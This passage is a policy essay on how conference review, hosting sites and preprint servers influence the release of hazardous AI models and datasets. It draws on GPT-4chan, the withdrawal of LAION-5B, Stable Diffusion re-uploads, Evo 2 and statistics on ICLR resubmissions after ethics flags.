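The original download page still matters after copies have spread, because most newcomers look there first. Adding an access form at that point will turn away many of the casual users who would have come later. A determined person will search for another copy and, if the model is well known, will probably find one.

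### What each decision reaches

| Decision or request | The paper's text | The authors' download page | Copies that others hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | Authors may revise the text to win the reviewer over | Authors may promise to restrict access | No effect |
| Conditional acceptance | Authors must make the stated changes | Chairs can require a gate and check that it exists | No effect |
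| Rejection | The paper stays out of this conference or journal, but the preprint remains | Authors can do as they like | No effect |
| Retraction | The publisher marks or removes the article, but the preprint may remain | No direct effect | No effect |
| Request to the hosting site | No effect | The site can restrict or remove the files | The site can remove re-uploads from its own pages only |

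Conditional acceptance gives chairs the most influence over a release, though NeurIPS used it for only eight papers in 2021. ICLR first tried it in 2023, for technically sound papers that were unclear on some ethical point. The authors had to address the ethics committee's concerns before the conference would consider full acceptance. If the condition were a gated release, a chair could check the download page. But the authors could remove the gate after publication, unless the condition said how long it had to stay and somebody kept checking.

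Rejection is harsher on the authors and less useful for controlling a release, since they no longer need to please anyone at that conference.

Hosting sites can act without the authors' agreement. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) is about companies such as Hugging Face, which give users easy access to models that other users have uploaded. It says these sites lower technical barriers for hundreds of thousands of people. A program chair who is worried about a model can write to the site, but so can anyone else, and the site decides under its own rules.

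### What authors change after a rejection

Most flagged papers at ICLR are rejected or withdrawn, so what their authors do next matters a lot. Nishi and colleagues traced some of these papers. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. Their 2021 data had no flags. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a lot.

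Of the flagged papers, 1,857 (74%) were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change the title, abstract, or list of coauthors before resubmitting, so Nishi and colleagues searched an index of academic publications for several combinations of these. They got 6,618 candidates, kept the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and concluded that 446 were resubmissions of the same project.

For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the resubmission into one of five categories.

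| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

A change of wording could be a new paragraph on harms, a longer limitations section or a more modest claim. Methods include data, models and experiments. Procedures include consent, oversight, access and release, so a paper would be among the 71 with a change in procedures if its team restricted access to the weights. Nishi and colleagues do not say how many of the 71 involved a change to a release, but the number is probably much smaller, because some involved obtaining consent or approval from a review board instead.

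Authors changed procedures or methods in response to 76 of the 446 flags (17%). This low figure understates how often authors respond to a valid concern, because some flags are mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, neither ethics reviewer saw a problem in about 35% of flagged papers. If the same share of these flags were unfounded, and none of those led to a change, authors would have acted on about 26% of the rest (76 out of 290).

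Nishi and colleagues could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest response. They also had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they report no measure of how often they agreed.

The flags also cover every kind of ethical concern, and an access gate is easier to add than most other remedies. Researchers who release hazardous models might therefore make more changes than the average author, or fewer if their weights are already public and a gate seems pointless.

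To find out why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read 25 complete review histories: 11 in which the research seemed to have changed, 6 in which the authors already followed the practice in question, and 8 with no apparent change. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, then left the concession out of the next version. Several treated the criticism as a dispute about the conventions of their field. In at least one case, the reviewer who raised the ethical concern gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or 5, so the authors had more to gain from answering the technical objections.

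Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics. Another thought several of the reviewers' points were fair but saw peer review as an editorial process. That author's group cut the disputed material, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for a new round of annotation. The third rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results almost untouched, and compared review to a coin flip. Three people are too few to represent the field, but the coin-flip comparison fits the NeurIPS experiment in which a second committee rarely flagged the same paper as the first.

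Authors could offer in July to restrict access to a hazardous model's weights, then drop the offer after a rejection in September and leave the weights open to everyone. The next reviewers would not know about the offer.

### GPT-4chan and the hosting site

In 2022, Hugging Face tried to restrict a model called GPT-4chan after its release, and the attempt is well documented. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had trained the model on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a section notorious for racist abuse. He let the model post there and uploaded its weights to Hugging Face. No conference or journal had reviewed the work. The model was offensive but gave nobody substantial help with serious harm. Recalling it still posed the same practical problem as recalling a dangerous model.

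The Gradient describes a public complaint that Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, made on 3 June 2022. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model publish more than 30,000 unfiltered messages. Oakden-Rayner joined the discussion and proposed a system like those for sensitive medical data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement.

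Kilcher asked in reply for a concrete harm that people could not also cause with older public models or a list of swear words. This is a reasonable test, and researchers have made the same argument in NeurIPS impact statements. One person in the thread answered that this model was exceptionally prone to abuse, and that someone who downloaded it could produce abuse in bulk.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said the company had debated the matter and decided to keep the model, provided that Kilcher clearly warned people about its problems and the page no longer had the widget that let visitors try it. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model, which had beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. He also said Hugging Face was working on a way to gate such models.

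Commenters pointed out that removing the widget did not stop downloads, which by then numbered more than a thousand. Hugging Face hurriedly finished its gating feature and turned it on for GPT-4chan. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the company went further and blocked all downloads indefinitely while it looked for a way to give researchers access. One user commented that they had clicked through the gate and still could not load the model, which is consistent with that report.

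Another user replied with two links. He had copied the smaller files to GitHub and the model itself to the Internet Archive.

Hugging Face could restrict its own copy without waiting for a review cycle, and a chair or reviewer could hardly have achieved more by asking it to. People who had already downloaded the model kept it, and anyone who read to the end of the discussion could find a mirror. The lasting gain was the gating feature, which later authors could use from the day they released a model.

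### LAION-5B after an award

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) presented a dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each paired with a caption. They trained image models on it to show that it worked, recommended it for academic research only, and warned against using it in products without careful checks. After peer review, NeurIPS published the paper in its 2022 datasets and benchmarks track and gave it an award. By then, other developers had used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators.

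In October 2021, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane published a critical study of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B from the same German nonprofit, LAION, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It is unclear whether ethics reviewers raised similar concerns about LAION-5B, because NeurIPS did not name any papers in its account of the 2022 ethics reviews.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used other software to find further candidates. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped validate the results. Developers had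 been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April.

NeurIPS reviewers could hardly have found these images themselves, because there were billions of links and looking at the worst ones could have been a crime. But they could have asked whether LAION had checked its links against the lists that child-protection organisations keep. LAION now recommends that check to anyone who collects images from the web, because its own filters missed the material.

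LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets contain only links, not images. But 404 Media quotes the Stanford report's warning that anyone who had used the links to download the images, even in late 2023, would possess thousands of illegal images. LAION urged everyone with a copy of the dataset to delete it or clean it, but it could not make them do so.

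The repair took more than eight months. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with over 16 million fingerprints from its partners and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had found to be live. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, and many of the links were probably dead. However, the figure covers only material the partners already knew about. On 30 August 2024, LAION released the cleaned dataset on Hugging Face to users who state their affiliation and accept conditions.

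Holders of the old LAION dataset can clean it by comparing it with the new version and deleting every link the new version lacks. They can't tell from the comparison which links led to illegal images, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other links.

LAION complained that it heard about the Stanford findings from a journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. Coordinated disclosure would have let LAION withdraw the dataset sooner.

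### Models trained on the withdrawn dataset

Deleting a few thousand links from a dataset does not clean a model already trained on it. Developers can retrain the model on cleaner data or try to suppress what it learned. It is also unclear how much these images affected the models. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, cautions that their presence does not necessarily mean they drastically influenced a model's output.

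Thiel still wanted the riskiest models off the internet. He told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially those often used to make abusive images and lacking safeguards against it. One older, lightly filtered version stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That was 254 days after the original dataset's withdrawal and a few days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why the model was still there. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained.

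Users have since put Stable Diffusion 1.5 back on Hugging Face. One page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, hosts an "archival re-upload", and its owner explains that Runway took down the original. The owner of another mirror, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, says it has no connection with Runway. Both users labeled the files openly, so Hugging Face could easily have found them.

The LAION-5B paper is still in the NeurIPS proceedings. Retracting it would not have removed any copies of the dataset, and would have made it harder for researchers to understand the many models that depend on the dataset. A prominent notice with a link to the cleaned dataset would be more useful.

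### Counting re-uploads and derivatives

Nobody seems to have measured how often people re-upload research models that the original authors have withdrawn. There are figures for two related problems.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved more than 5,000 models that imitate real people to Hugging Face after the model-sharing site Civitai banned them. People had used such models to make sexual images. These were not research models, but the case suggests how little one site's ban can achieve when another site accepts the same files.

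Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database lists as unsafe, for example because opening the file can run hidden code. The danger here is to whoever downloads the model. Nguyen and colleagues found more than 21,000 references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in over 5,000 public software projects. They also found 419 fine-tuned derivatives and more than 1,200 online applications. One model that classifies the mood of a text had about 655,000 downloads, 24 derivatives and mentions in 449 projects.

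People used these models despite a public warning, so a chair who settles for a warning on a hazardous model's page should expect little from it. The study is weaker evidence about removal, because if Hugging Face deleted the file, any project that downloads the model from the site each time it runs would stop working.

Researchers could use similar methods to track copies of withdrawn research models. An exact copy has the same digital fingerprint as the original, and many uploaders of fine-tuned versions name the model they started from. This would give only a minimum count, because fine-tuning changes the fingerprint and uploaders who want to hide a model's origin can leave the name out.

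### What preprint servers look for

A preprint server could stop a paper before it becomes public. The biology server bioRxiv checks submissions for plagiarism, for offensive or unscientific content, and for material that might endanger health or biosecurity. The check is brief because authors use preprints to publish quickly.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that bioRxiv and the journals have not meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since the rise of generative AI. The existing rules mostly cover particular pathogens and experiments, and a model that proposes new proteins may involve neither.

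To see what was getting through, Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search picked out 2,361 of them, and GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 papers whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion. At the same rate, the full 2,361 would include about 550 flagged preprints over two years, or roughly five a week, which is few enough for a server to have an expert look at each one.

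The scores are a rough guide at best. GPT-4.1 gave the papers an average score of 1.16, but when Sharma and colleagues gave the same papers to gpt-oss-120b, the average was 0.19, so the number of flags depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1's repeated scores fell short of the usual standard for reliable conclusions on all 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues also say that a flag means only that an abstract contains relevant information, and that many of these studies have legitimate public-health aims.

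Their keywords came from official lists of pathogens and toxins, technical protocols and policy terms, so their search has the same weakness they criticise. Their complaint about the rules is still convincing because they base it on the wording of the policies, not on the scores.

Better preprint screening would have a limited effect on the release of models, because the weights are usually hosted on a different site from the manuscript. A group whose preprint was rejected could leave the model online and announce it on a blog.

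### What was already settled for Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2 made their most important safety decision before training, when they excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the data. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced the release of the preprint, weights, code and training data on 19 February 2025. That was 378 days before *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* appeared in *Nature*.

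A referee who thought the exclusions too narrow could have asked for more tests or a franker discussion. Asking for a different model would have been much harder, because training had taken several months on more than 2,000 specialised chips, and the first version would have stayed in circulation. By publication day, people had downloaded the training data more than 48,000 times, according to the Arc Institute. Other researchers had used Evo 2 to make a smaller model for studying how DNA folds, and it needs about 500 times less computing time and memory.

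Choosing the data early also gave the developers a relatively durable safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made protein models with 35 million to 3 billion weights worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on others. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing data to see how hard it was to restore the lost ability. Earlier studies had found that strict filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing power to undo than safeguards added after training.

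The extra expense does not stop a skilled team from adding substantially to a public model after its release. The Arc Institute's own scientists fine-tuned Evo 2 on thousands of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the 285 new viruses they designed worked in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people and may help treat resistant infections, but neither the developers nor *Nature* can prevent others from trying to extend the model themselves.

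### Moving review forward

The obvious response is to review research while it can still change, and Nishi and colleagues propose an early ethics submission for this purpose. They also propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, which would still let the new conference reach its own verdict.

A large conference could manage the extra work of disclosure. If 74% of the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026 were rejected or withdrawn, about 820 would carry a flag to their next venue. Reviewing them would take about 164 ethics reviewers, with one reviewer per paper and five papers per reviewer. NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, though it also needed them for new flags, and ICML had only 56 in 2026.

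The rule would also harm some authors. Perhaps a third of flags are unfounded, and a mistaken one would follow a paper to each new venue. Keeping flags confidential and letting authors dispute them would reduce the harm. Authors could also submit to a conference that doesn't ask about earlier flags, so the rule would work best if NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR adopted it together.

An early ethics submission would cost far more if it applied to everyone. ICML alone received over 24,000 papers in 2026, and many authors would be reluctant to describe an unfinished idea to possible competitors. Reviewers would also have less to go on. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, relate this to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980: people who intervene early have more control but too little information, and people who wait have the information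 but less control. (Benjamin Trump, the first author, is not the US president.)

Trump and colleagues suggest focusing on the "embargo window", the time between when a developer discovers a worrying ability in a model and when it releases the model publicly. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave it to about 50 partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a voluntary channel for developers to give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. Trump and colleagues think biological models may need weeks or months. They want the window to close when a specific task is done, such as an independent audit or an update to the screening of DNA orders.

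They also admit that companies could abuse such a pause to keep out competitors or to move decisions out of public view. A university group is less likely to have those motives, and it can do the same on a small scale by holding back its weights until the decision. At a journal, the wait could be long. The Evo 2 team would have held back its model for more than a year, and other scientists would have lost that time for useful work with it.

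Funders can act before there is a paper or model to withhold. The Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024, encourages them to review biosecurity risks before awarding a grant. This could reach developers who never submit a paper, if they need outside money. At the National Academies workshop, however, James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience said that when experts reviewed a sensitive report his company had written with Microsoft, their opinions depended largely on their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious had outsized influence, he said, because reviews of this kind tend to remove information until nobody objects.

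A sensible compromise would be to require early review only in a few high-risk fields and to limit the submission to one page. Before training, a group would state what data it plans to use, who will be able to open the checkpoints, and how it intends to release the model. The group should know this by then, and a reviewer could read it in a few minutes.

### Do authors anticipate review?

Defenders of the present system can reply that review has most of its effect before anyone submits a paper. Authors who want their papers accepted will avoid what they think reviewers might object to. If so, counts of flags and rejections miss most of the benefit.

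Some authors take precautions unprompted. *Protein Set Transformer* discusses the risks of a model trained on viral proteins. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans, and they mention other teams that had filtered their data or restricted predictions. They could have been motivated by their own values, advice from colleagues or the example of those other teams. The Evo 2 developers attributed their data exclusions to ethical and safety concerns, without mentioning a journal.

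The resubmissions at ICLR are evidence that authors don't do much to anticipate ethics review. These authors had just received an ethical objection and many were preparing for another round of review, yet 83% either changed nothing or changed mainly the wording. They may have guessed, correctly, that the next reviewers would probably not raise the objection. The sample leaves out the authors who anticipate objections best, because reviewers don't flag their papers.

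USENIX Security required an ethics appendix in 2026 and has made it optional for 2027, which allows a fairer test of the requirement's effect. Researchers could compare how often its authors restrict access to models in the two years, using IEEE S&P as a control if its rules stay the same. A clear fall at USENIX alone would suggest that the requirement had been influencing authors, although USENIX's simultaneous change to its rules on sharing artifacts could also explain it.

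Researchers could also save the download pages of new models every week and match them to papers, to see when gates were added and removed. Authors who had a gate in place before submitting and kept it after a rejection presumably thought it was worthwhile. If gates tended to disappear within weeks of a decision, authors had been adding them to satisfy reviewers.

A conference could also run an experiment. In January, months before the deadline, it could tell a random half of the previous year's authors that reviewers will ask how they store and release their weights. It would then compare the two groups' releases. Few of the models would be hazardous, so the organisers would have to count every release in fields such as biology and security, and probably repeat the experiment for several years.
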